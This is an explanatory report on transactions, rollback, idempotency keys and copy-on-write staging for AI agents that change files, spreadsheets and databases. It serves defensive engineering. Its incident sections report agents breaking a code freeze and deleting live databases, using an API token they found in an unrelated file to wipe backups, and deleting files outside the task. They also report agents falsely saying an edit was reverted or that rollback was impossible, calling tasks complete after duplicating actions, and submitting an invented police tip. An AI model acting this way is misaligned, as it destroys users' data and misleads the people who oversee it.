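# Transactions, Rollback and Invariant Checks for AI Agents That Edit Files, Spreadsheets and Databases

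## What would it mean for an agent's edits to be a transaction?

In computing, a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Database engineers developed the idea in the 1970s for jobs such as moving money between two bank accounts, where a program that stops partway can debit one account without crediting the other. Databases have offered transactions ever since, but folders of files, spreadsheets and mail systems mostly offer nothing as strong. For a long time this hardly mattered, because a person at the keyboard could see when a job had stopped halfway.

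AI agents now do some of that work. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call. A tool call is one request to a program or service, such as a request to write a file or run a query. An artifact is a lasting object that the agent changes, such as a file, workbook or database table.

The software that runs an agent usually handles these calls one at a time. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software checks or approves a request, executes it directly on the real system and loads the result into the agent's memory. Someone may approve each of forty calls, but no one ever accepts or rejects the forty as a group. In a database transaction, that decision comes at the commit, when changes become permanent or visible to others. An agent of this kind commits after every step, often before it has read whatever would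 have shown that the step was a mistake.

### A price rise that stops at row 600

Suppose a company keeps 1,000 products in a database table, with prices that total $50,000. Someone tells an agent to raise every price by 3%, refresh a quote workbook that uses those prices, and email the quote to a customer. The new prices should total $51,500, give or take $5 for rounding each price to the cent.

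The agent writes a short script that raises the prices row by row and saves each row as it goes. The script crashes after row 600. If those 600 products cost $30,000 between them, the table can end up in several states:

| State | First 600 products | Last 400 products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| After the crash | $30,900 | $20,000 | $50,900 |
| After a rerun from the top | $31,827 | $20,600 | $52,427 |
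| As intended | $30,900 | $20,600 | $51,500 |

The table now totals $50,900, which isn't the result anyone asked for, and nothing in it marks where the script stopped. Each price looks reasonable by itself. If the agent sees the error and runs the script again, the first 600 prices go up by 6.09% in total, and the table's total is $927 too high. If the agent misses the error, it goes on to the workbook, and the customer receives a quote that mixes old and new prices.

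### The four properties

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea of a transaction to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then a signature binds all of them or none. Gray listed three properties of transactions: atomicity, consistency and durability. In 1983 Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, added isolation and coined the acronym ACID for the four properties.

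Atomicity means that either all 1,000 prices rise or none does, so the table must never be left with a total of $50,900. Haerder and Reuter add that, whatever happens, the user must know which of the two states the table is in. An agent that can tell whether the total is $50,000 or $51,500 knows whether to start the update or move on.

Consistency means that a transaction takes the data from one legal state to another. A state is legal if it meets conditions that someone has written down, now usually called invariants. For example, one invariant might require that no price is negative, and another that every line of the quote matches the product table. Consistency doesn't prevent errors that the invariants don't cover. A run that mistakenly raised prices by 30% would satisfy both of these invariants and commit.

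Isolation means that others working at the same time cannot see the intermediate steps. A colleague who opens the price list while the script is at row 600 should get the old list. If the colleague's order program instead picks up one of the raised prices, and the agent's run then fails and is undone, the order is based on a price that never officially existed. Haerder and Reuter argue that without isolation a transaction cannot really be reset, because its changes have already spread to other work.

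Durability means that committed results survive later failures. Once the new prices are committed, a power cut does not bring back the old ones. If someone discovers the next morning that 3% was the wrong figure, they need another transaction to correct the prices.

The email fits this scheme badly. Gray separated protected actions, which the system must be able to undo, from "real" actions, which nobody can undo. Gray's examples of real actions involved cash dispensers and airplane wings. Sending a quote to a customer is also a real action. Gray's rule was to defer such actions until commit, so the email would wait in a queue while the prices and the workbook were still provisional.

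These actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put them at 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million agent tool calls, and gave an email to a customer as the example. The figure is rough because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call without seeing the rest of the session. Even so, 0.8% is one call in 125, and some agents make hundreds of calls in a run.

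### Logs and snapshots

Databases normally get atomicity and durability from write-ahead logging. Before the database changes a row on disk, it writes a record to a separate file, the log. The record identifies the transaction and the row, and holds the old and new values. When every change is in the log, the database adds a commit record. Writing this record commits the transaction, and all of the transaction's changes are provisional until then.

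After a crash, a recovery program reads the log. For the price run, it finds 600 entries and no commit record, so it restores the 600 old values and the table totals $50,000 again. If the crash had come just after the commit record, with some new prices still only in memory, the program would have written the new values from the log, bringing the total to $51,500. Gray compared the log to the thread that Theseus followed back out of the Labyrinth. Following the thread undid his journey but did not revive the Minotaur, which was not a protected object.

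Recovery can crash too, so undoing must be safe to repeat. This is a good reason for the log to hold values rather than instructions. Recovery can write $40.00 into a row twice and still leave the right price, but dividing the price by 1.03 twice would make it too low.

A snapshot is a cruder record, a copy of the whole state at one moment. Databases use snapshots together with the log. If a disk fails, Haerder and Reuter's procedure starts from an old copy and reapplies every transaction committed since. A copy made beforehand may be the only protection for an artifact with no log, such as the quote workbook.

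Restoring a snapshot reverts everything in it, including data the agent never touched. If the agent's snapshot dates from 9:00, a colleague corrects product 812 at 9:05, and someone restores the snapshot at 9:10, the colleague's correction disappears along with the agent's mistakes. Undoing from the log would have changed only the agent's own rows. A snapshot also restores only what it contains, so a copy of the database does not bring back the workbook. The state that a saved copy covers is its recovery boundary, and the email is outside every such boundary.

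### Checking the version before writing

Two writers can damage each other's work even if nothing crashes. The agent reads product 812's price as $80.00 and calculates a new price of $82.40. Before the agent saves it, a colleague cuts the price to $75.00. The agent then writes $82.40 over the colleague's change, an error known as a lost update.

A lock prevents this by making the colleague wait until the agent has finished. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, thought locks wasteful where collisions are rare. If two processes each touch one of *n* objects at random, a lock is really needed only about once in every *n* transactions. Their alternative has three phases:

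1. In the read phase the transaction reads whatever it likes, but makes all its changes on private copies. The system keeps a list of what it has read.
2. In the validation phase the system goes through the transactions that have committed since this one began, and checks whether any of them wrote something on that list.
3. If none did, the write phase puts the private copies in place of the originals. Otherwise the transaction discards its copies and starts again.

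A simpler form puts a version number on each row. The agent read product 812 at version 7, so its write goes through only if the row is still at version 7. The colleague's cut has changed the version to 8, so the write fails and the agent has to redo its calculation from $75.00, which gives $77.25.

The simpler form protects only the rows the agent writes. Suppose the quote also depends on a customer discount, which the agent reads but doesn't change. Someone can change the discount during the run, and every version check on the prices will still pass. Kung and Robinson's validation would detect the change because it covers what a transaction has read.

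### Sagas and compensation

Some jobs last too long for either method. A company cannot lock its price table overnight while a customer thinks about a quote. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of ordinary transactions, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. If some of the saga's transactions don't complete, the system runs compensating transactions to amend those that did.

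Gray had described the need six years earlier, using the example of a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel from separate companies. The travel agent cannot abort a finished booking and can only cancel it with a new transaction.

As a saga, the price job would commit the new prices, save the refreshed workbook, and then send the email. Each step needs its own compensation: lowering the prices to their old values, refreshing the workbook from the restored prices, and sending a second email that withdraws the quote. If the workbook step fails, the system lowers the prices and stops.

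The drawback is that outsiders can see the intermediate stages. If a customer paid $41.20 for a $40.00 product during that hour, lowering the price again doesn't refund the extra $1.20. Compensation offsets an earlier change without erasing it, and someone has to decide what counts as an offset in each case. Gray wanted every step to record its own compensating transaction in a log. If all else failed, the compensation might just be the message "Help, I can't handle this", sent to a human.

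### Idempotency keys

None of these methods covers what an agent should do when it gets no reply. Suppose it asks the mail service to send the quote and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or the email may have been sent and only the confirmation lost.

Resending is harmless if the operation is idempotent, which means that doing it many times has the same result as doing it once. "Set the price to $41.20" is idempotent; "raise the price by 3%" and "send this email" are not. An idempotency key gives operations of the latter sort the same safety. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, set out the procedure. The client attaches a unique value to its request, and the service remembers it. If the same key comes back with the same content, the service answers as though for the original request and does nothing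 new. If the key comes back with different content, the service should refuse the request with an error. (Gray's system did something similar in 1981: it numbered the deferred actions so that it could discard duplicates.)

A careful agent might skip the key and look in the Sent folder before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this approach with nine models and six simulated services. The six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes when just the confirmation was lost, because they checked first, but in 56% when the original request was still in transit. Checking cannot help with a delayed request because, until it arrives, the Sent folder looks the same as if the request had been lost. An agent that resends after a lost request will therefore also resend after a delayed one. Only a key solves this problem, unless the agent knows the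 longest time a request can stay in transit and waits that long.

### Where agents differ from database programs

These methods were designed for ordinary programs, which a programmer writes once and which do the same thing on every run. An agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026), which reworks the four properties for agents, points out that agents find the resources they need during the run, so nobody can list the conflicts in advance. Optimistic validation still works well enough, since it builds its list as the transaction reads. Sagas are harder to use with agents because someone has to supply a compensation for every step, and nobody knows beforehand what the steps will be.

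Agents also take longer than the transactions Gray described, which lived "for a second or two". In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, and the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Anthropic also mentions systems of several agents that work for hours. A long run gives other people more time to change data the agent has read, so validation fails more often. If a transaction kept failing, Kung and Robinson's method was to lock the whole database until it finished, which seems impractical for a 45-minute run on a live price table.

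Gray suggested that long transactions hold locks only while making changes. Other users can then see and build on uncommitted values, which makes undoing harder. If the agent raises the price of product 812 from $80.00 to $82.40 and a colleague then takes off $5.00, restoring the old price wipes out the colleague's change. Recording the difference works better, because subtracting $2.40 from the current $77.40 gives the correct price of $75.00. But if the log records the change as a 3% increase, reversing it by dividing by 1.03 gives $75.15. Gray remarked that no one knew how far recording differences would generalise.

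A conventional program that retries a request sends the same bytes again, but an agent may reword the email. Even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, rounding differences in the hardware can change the text, as *ACRFence* (2026) notes, and a service may then accept the retry as a new request. Whether a reworded retry is caught depends largely on how the key used to detect duplicates is computed. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the software computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a time window, so changing one word in the email would produce a new key and, presumably, a second email. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses only chosen fields of the request. If those fields were the customer and the quote number, a reworded email would keep its key, but a corrected quote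 under the same number would look like a duplicate and never be sent.

Leaving the key to the model is risky as well. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and a spare. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. An agent may also repeat a job that never failed. In one *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) test run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a checkout worth 155 loyalty points. When a simulated user then pressed it for details that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly said it had made up the result. It later ran the whole checkout again, bringing the balance to 310. Using one key for the whole task, rather than a fresh key for each call, could have prevented the repeat.

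Finally, many tools offer no undo, and many accept no key. In Li's simulated services, which were modelled on real ones, only billing and one social platform accepted keys, and a sent email could not be undone. When Li added keys to every write that needed one, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

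## What has gone wrong when agents changed real data?

The price run in the example crashed and left its table half-changed. In the cases that make the news, the agent has usually finished without an error but deleted data its owner needed. How much the owner recovered depended mostly on whether a copy existed out of reach of the agent's commands.

### Test work on live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs an application from the user's descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to his posts, which Fortune summarised that month, the agent ran commands anyway and wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work.

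The agent was wrong about that. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, credit the platform's rollback. Both accounts may be true if Lemkin started the rollback by hand. Most of the story comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live application.

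The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database because test and live data were not separated. Replit responded by separating test and live databases automatically, which has much the same effect as giving each agent its own branch of the data. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The false statement about rollback could also have done harm, since a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there.

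A year later, Antipov (2026) reported the same mix-up in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"): Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for the test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov saw the case as a lesson in the harm that unlimited access rights can cause.

### Backups within the agent's reach

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in the company's test environment. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and then, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, found an API token (a string that works as a password between programs) in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume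 held the live database and its backups, so a single call deleted both, which Crane says took nine seconds.

Two protections were missing besides a separate backup. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but the one used here gave access to everything in the account. Railway also kept volumes deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab concedes both points in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and adds that API deletions now wait 48 hours too.

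The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain. When Crane asked it to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be right, but a model produces such an explanation afterwards from the conversation, so Live Science is right to warn against reading it as a confession.

Live Science and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both date the deletion to 24 April, but sources disagree about the damage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident entry with an AI-written summary, lists "significant data loss", whereas Railway says it restored everything. Early reports drew on Crane's first post, which described PocketOS still reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company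 database in nine seconds*, PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the restore took about an hour. They could both be right if the restore itself took an hour at the end of a two-day wait.

Railway recovered the data from "disaster backups", which it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure. PocketOS could not have counted on these backups. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, Railway staff replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A third customer, who had deleted part of a database by running a command in the database itself, asked for the same recovery as PocketOS in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone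 replied that these were "two very different scenarios".

Kaya and colleagues describe a similar rescue from February 2026. A coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It ran a command that removes every resource listed in a record of the system, but the record was out of date. The command deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff happened to hold internally. Both companies had backups, but the credentials that could delete the data could also delete the backups.

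### Deletions that went to the wrong place

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relied on the post, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relied on TechRadar's article, so the developer's account is the only source for the story.

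According to that account, the agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data, and most of its jobs went well. While rebuilding a test environment, it came across junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as real folders, followed them into the live files and deleted files there. The deletions also wrecked the project's Git repository, which stored earlier versions of the files, and that history could not be recovered. Readers on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote copy.

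The test environment looked separate, but its links led outside it. A copy of the repository on another machine would have saved the history. A limit on deletions would also have helped. The agent deleted about 470 files a second on average, so a rule that paused it after 1,000 files would have stopped it in just over two seconds.

The month before, another Reddit user had asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* retells the story, which again rests on the user's account alone. The agent decided it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it. It was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `/c/Users/` is another way to write `C:\Users\`. It mistook the user's real home directory for the misplaced backup and ran `rm -rf` on it, then reported, "Sorry, typo." That command deletes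 a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

In this case, the agent did the damage while trying to undo its own mistake. A database undoes only the changes recorded in its log, but this agent guessed what it had created. If the surrounding software had kept a list of the files and folders the agent created and let it delete only those, the command would have failed.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus. He got the files back through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware reported the incident in November 2026, based on Baude's own account, in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The agent did not stage its changes. If it had worked on a private copy, Baude could have seen that files were missing before accepting the result.

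The cause of a fourth case is disputed. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet cited sources who said an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a competition show, weeks before its release. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from raw footage. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

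### A tip that nobody could take back

Restoring a backup can't undo a message that has already been sent. In July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up small tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, then filled in and submitted the tip form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had invented the sighting, and the site gave no description of a killer.

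Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Such a list permits any action that nobody thought to include, and Anthropic admitted in its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

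The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in the week of the report, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic and the police both confirm the case, so it doesn't depend on one person's word.

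Restoring every Anthropic machine to its state on 17 July would not have removed the tip from the police site's records. The tip did not reach detectives because the site marked it as spam, which Anthropic had no part in. The missing protection was again staging, since the software could have held the outgoing form until someone approved it, or sent the model to copies of web pages. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

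### Six kinds of failure

Almost all of these incidents involve deletion, but complaints from ordinary users are more varied. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, reviewed 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and confirmed 547 safety failures.

In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live system and leave the existing code alone. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. The agent then claimed to have reverted the edit, but changes remained. In another case, an agent setting up cloud services for a small dataset created unnecessary duplicate services and chose a database costing $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A third agent relied on a document that was eight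 days out of date and tried to overwrite a working live system with redundant code.

With these added, the failures fall into six kinds:

| Kind of failure | In the price job | Reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Partial change: only some of the intended changes take effect | The script stops after 600 of 1,000 prices | The unfinished revert in Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Destructive change: needed data disappears | The agent deletes the product table | Replit, PocketOS, the 48,218 files |
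| Lost update: old information overwrites newer work | The agent writes $82.40 over a colleague's $75.00 | The attempt to overwrite a live system from an old document (a near miss) |
| Change beyond the request: the agent alters something outside its task | The agent also "tidies" the customer discounts | The edited configuration file; the lecture notes |
| Duplicated effect: one intended action happens twice | The customer receives two quotes | The duplicated cloud services |
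| Valid but wrong content: the system accepts a false or mistaken entry | Prices rise by 30% | The false police tip |

These kinds of mistake overlap. Nobody asked the agent at PocketOS to delete anything, so its mistake was both destructive and beyond the request. Separating them is still useful because they need different remedies. An offsite backup would have spared PocketOS its outage, but it would not have alerted the developer with the cloud bill to the problem.

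### What the reports leave out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and analysed the impact of the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Damaging writes, such as replacing real content with placeholders or emptying files, made up 44% of these, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Among the reports that showed whether the data could be recovered, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of it, 31% described damage that was easy to repair, and the rest described damage that took the user substantial effort to fix.

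Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that included this information. That figure is probably too high for failures in general, because people don't report damage they haven't noticed. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but a wrong price in one row may never be noticed, so silent corruption has to be measured by experiment.

The reports also don't show how often agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records, of which 92 were safety failures with no attacker involved. Of those 92, 87 led to real harm, but harmless failures rarely get written up, so this 95% figure can't be applied to such failures in general. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say that their counts cannot support a failure rate. Nobody knows how many agent runs took place over the same period, and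 people seldom report cases where a safeguard worked.

Kaya and colleagues gave six small open-weight models database tasks with built-in hazards, using each database's default setup and no extra backup. Depending on the model, they permanently lost protected data in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. A stronger model doing ordinary work may have a very different rate, since these tasks were designed to trip the models up.

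## How can file edits be staged and undone?

If a program stops halfway through overwriting the quote workbook in place, the old contents are gone and the new ones are incomplete. The usual remedy is to write the new contents to a temporary file in the same folder, tell the operating system to flush that file to disk, and then rename it over the original. On Linux and macOS the rename happens in a single step, so anyone who opens the workbook gets either the whole old version or the whole new one. Without the flush, the rename might reach the disk before the new contents do, and a power cut then could leave an empty workbook.

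Replacing ten files takes ten renames. If the program crashes after the fourth, each file is intact, but four are new and six are old. If all ten are in one folder, the program can prepare a complete new folder and then switch a single link from the old folder to the new one. But this replaces everything in the folder, including anything a colleague saved there in the meantime, and it doesn't help if the files are in different places.

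### Versions in Git

Git, the version-control system most programmers use, can record changes to many files as a single update in its own storage. A commit is a saved version of all the files Git tracks, and a branch is essentially a name that points to the latest commit. When someone commits ten changed files, Git stores their contents first and then moves the branch to the new commit. If the computer crashes before the branch moves, it still points to the old version. To restore an old version, Git rewrites the files in the working folder one by one, so a crash can leave a mixture of versions there. The stored version is still intact, so Git can start the restore again.

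Agent tools use Git in two main ways. A worktree is a second working folder attached to the same repository, with its own branch, so an agent can stage edits there while a person works in the first folder. A shadow repository is a hidden, separate repository that tracks the user's own folder and can record a version after every edit without cluttering the project's history. With a shadow repository, the agent edits the live files instead of staging changes, and the user can undo the edits afterwards.

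Neither covers everything an agent can change. Developers usually set Git to ignore downloaded packages, build output and files that hold passwords. Agent frameworks that set changes aside with Git therefore miss changes to these files, as Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit*. Large and binary files are awkward too. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, object that a worktree duplicates every file, whether or not the agent will change it, and that Git works best with text. Git can store each version of the quote workbook, but it can't show which cells changed.

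Git also can't restore files outside the project, such as settings in the user's home directory. If an agent upgrades installed software and then restores the project, the upgrade stays. According to DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a tool for saving terminal sessions, a restore point may also need to include running processes, data in memory and background jobs. The repository itself is normally inside the project folder, so a stray deletion can destroy it, as happened to the developer who lost 48,218 files.

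### Copy-on-write

A copy-on-write filesystem captures every change to the files under it, whether or not Git tracks them. The agent works in what looks like a full copy of the folder but is the original with an empty private layer on top, so no files are copied to create it.

1. When the agent reads a file, the filesystem looks in the private layer first. If the file isn't there, the read falls through to the original.
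2. When the agent first changes a file, the filesystem copies it into the private layer and makes the change there. Later reads return this copy.
3. When the agent deletes a file, the filesystem puts a marker called a tombstone in the private layer. Without the tombstone, the next read would fall through and find the original again.
4. A commit removes everything with a tombstone from the original folder, then copies the changed files into it.
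5. An abort throws away the private layer. The original never changed.

Step 4 deletes files before copying new ones because the agent may have deleted a file and then created another with the same name. If the commit copied first, it could then delete the new file. Linux's layered filesystem, OverlayFS, has no commit command, so people who build on it have to write their own. In a 2026 talk, also called *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng warned that copying OverlayFS's private layer back with a standard tool transfers the edits but not the deletions.

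A private layer lets the user review changes before accepting them. Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a tool for confining agents' commands, can preview the captured changes, commit them, discard them or keep them for inspection. The layer protects only the folder beneath it, so AgentFS, from the database company Turso, blocks most writes outside the working folder.

### BranchFS

Wang and Zheng's BranchFS is a copy-on-write filesystem that runs on top of an ordinary one and needs no administrator rights. Its branches can be nested, so an agent might try three ways to fix a bug and two variants of one of them, each in a separate branch. A variant commits to its parent branch, so its changes reach the real files only when the parent also commits.

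BranchFS took 292 microseconds to create a branch in a folder of 100 files and 310 microseconds in a folder of 10,000. The folder's size hardly matters because BranchFS only has to set up an empty layer. Committing 1 KB of changes took 317 microseconds, 100 KB took 514 microseconds, and 1 MB took 2.1 milliseconds. These are medians of ten trials on a modest machine with 8 GB of memory. A call to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds, so an agent could open a new branch at every step without a noticeable delay.

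BranchFS is less efficient at editing and reading files. Changing one byte of a 1 MB file copies the whole file, whereas Btrfs, a Linux filesystem with built-in copy-on-write, would copy about 4 KB. BranchFS read a large file at 19% of normal speed, or 82% with an option that requires special privileges.

Wang and Zheng call the commit atomic, but the steps they list copy the files one after another, with no log or other means for BranchFS to finish or reverse the copying after a power cut. "Atomic" here probably describes only what other programs see while the machine is running. Links are another gap, because BranchFS will follow a link out of a branch to the real file if the link gives that file's full path. Similar links led the agent to those 48,218 files.

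### When a colleague edits the same file

Suppose the quote's supporting text files are in one folder. At 9:00 the agent opens a branch, edits `prices.csv`, `letter.txt` and `terms.txt`, and deletes the folder `old-drafts`. Meanwhile a colleague wants to change the payment period in `terms.txt` from 30 days to 14.

In Wang and Zheng's design, the original folder is read-only while any branch exists, so the colleague has to open a second branch. The first branch to commit applies its changes to the original and invalidates its sibling branches. If the colleague commits at 9:05, the agent's next file operation fails and none of its changes reach the original. The agent has to start again from the new version, even though only one of its four changes overlapped with the colleague's. If the agent commits first, the colleague has to redo the edit.

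This rule suits an agent that is trying three fixes for the same bug in parallel and wants only one of them. Kung and Robinson's validation would also have rejected the later of these two commits, because both branches had read and changed `terms.txt`. But it would accept two branches that had worked on unrelated files. BranchFS's rule would still reject the later one, which makes it a poor fit for people who share a folder.

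The released software seems to behave differently. According to the documentation for Multikernel's *BranchFS* from June 2026, other branches stay usable after one commits, and the listed commit steps don't include a check for changes made in the meantime. If the colleague commits at 9:05 and the agent at 9:10, the agent's copy of `terms.txt`, which dates from 9:00, replaces the colleague's and the payment period goes back to 30 days. This is called a lost update. Anyone who relies on the stricter rule should test it on their installed version. Even the stricter rule can't protect a colleague who opens the original folder directly, because BranchFS can block only the writes that pass through it.

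A merge would compare the original 9:00 version of each file with the agent's version and the colleague's. Only the agent changed `prices.csv` and `letter.txt`, so the merge would take the agent's versions. It would also keep the agent's deletion of `old-drafts`, since the colleague didn't change that folder. Both changed `terms.txt`. The merge would combine their edits if they changed different lines, but someone would have to choose between the edits if they changed the same line.

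| Rule | Colleague's edit to `terms.txt` | Agent's edits and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First commit wins, colleague commits first | Kept | All discarded |
| First commit wins, agent commits first | Discarded | All kept |
| Branches stay usable, agent commits last | Overwritten without warning | All kept |
| Merge | Kept, unless both changed the same line | Kept, except where both changed the same line |

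Merging loses the least work, but a merge without conflicts can still produce nonsense. Suppose the agent had added a line that offered the new prices to customers who pay within 30 days. The merged file would then give two payment periods. BranchFS can't merge branches yet. Wang and Zheng list merging as future work, starting with the simplest case, in which the branches changed different files.

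### Restoring running programs along with files

Restoring files while a program is running can create a new mismatch between the files and the program's memory. A Python session that has loaded the new `prices.csv` keeps those prices in memory after someone restores the old file, and may later write them back. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) always restores the files and the running program together.

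DeltaBox stores files in a stack of copy-on-write layers. At each checkpoint it freezes the current private layer and puts an empty one on top. To roll back, it switches to the stack it recorded at the checkpoint, which takes 0.19 milliseconds however old the checkpoint is. It checkpoints programs with fork, an operating-system call that duplicates a process but lets both copies share memory until one changes it. At each checkpoint the agent's process forks and the duplicate stays frozen. A rollback ends the current process and forks a new one from the frozen duplicate. DeltaBox does this between actions, when no file is half-written. It also saves a slower copy to disk in case it needs the memory for something else.

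Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox by replaying recorded attempts to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The agent often returned to earlier states to try something else, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks per run. A DeltaBox checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds on average, all of it while the agent was already waiting for the model, and a rollback took 1.86 milliseconds. E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine each time, took 1,072 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 425 for a rollback. Saving and restoring took up 1–2% of the running time with DeltaBox, and 39–51% with E2B and a similar system. However, DeltaBox needs an extra operating system kernel module and restores only the files in the task's own repository.

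NVIDIA's TimeTravelContainer is meant for tools that hold gigabytes of data in memory and take minutes to load. It duplicates a whole running container, an isolated environment with its own programs, memory, files and internal network connections. The duplicates share each 4 KB page of memory until one of them writes to it. TimeTravelContainer needs no administrator rights or kernel changes because it handles the container's system calls in an ordinary program. It also works with binary files because it shares whole files without needing to interpret their contents.

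Guo and colleagues tested live forking on Innovus, a commercial chip-design program. Saving a session and loading it into a second copy of Innovus took 86.5 seconds, while forking it live took 1.03 seconds. After some editing, six forked sessions used 12.2 GB of memory, compared with 27.9 GB for six separate ones. In a second test, the program KLayout checked proposed repairs to chip layouts. The time for ten rounds fell from 23.7 hours to 2.5 hours on the slowest design and by about half on small designs.

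These tests replayed fixed sequences of commands without a language model, so the times exclude the model's delays. A complete Innovus job would also speed up far less than 84-fold, because routing the chip's wires takes most of the time.

### Choosing when to save

Saving running programs takes much longer than saving files. In *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), file snapshots took tens of milliseconds, while most snapshots of running programs took between 0.7 and 1 second. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the task. Wu and colleagues replayed tasks that agents had already solved, crashed each run once at a random point, and tried several ways of recovering.

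On SWE-bench, where only the final code counts, restoring the conversation and the files rescued every run. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks often depend on programs running in the background, the same method rescued only 28% of runs by Claude Code and 42% by another agent, iFlow. Restoring only the conversation rescued 8% to 13% of runs across the two benchmarks. Saving everything after every turn always worked, but with 96 agents' sandboxes on one machine, it made Claude Code's runs take up to 3.78 times as long.

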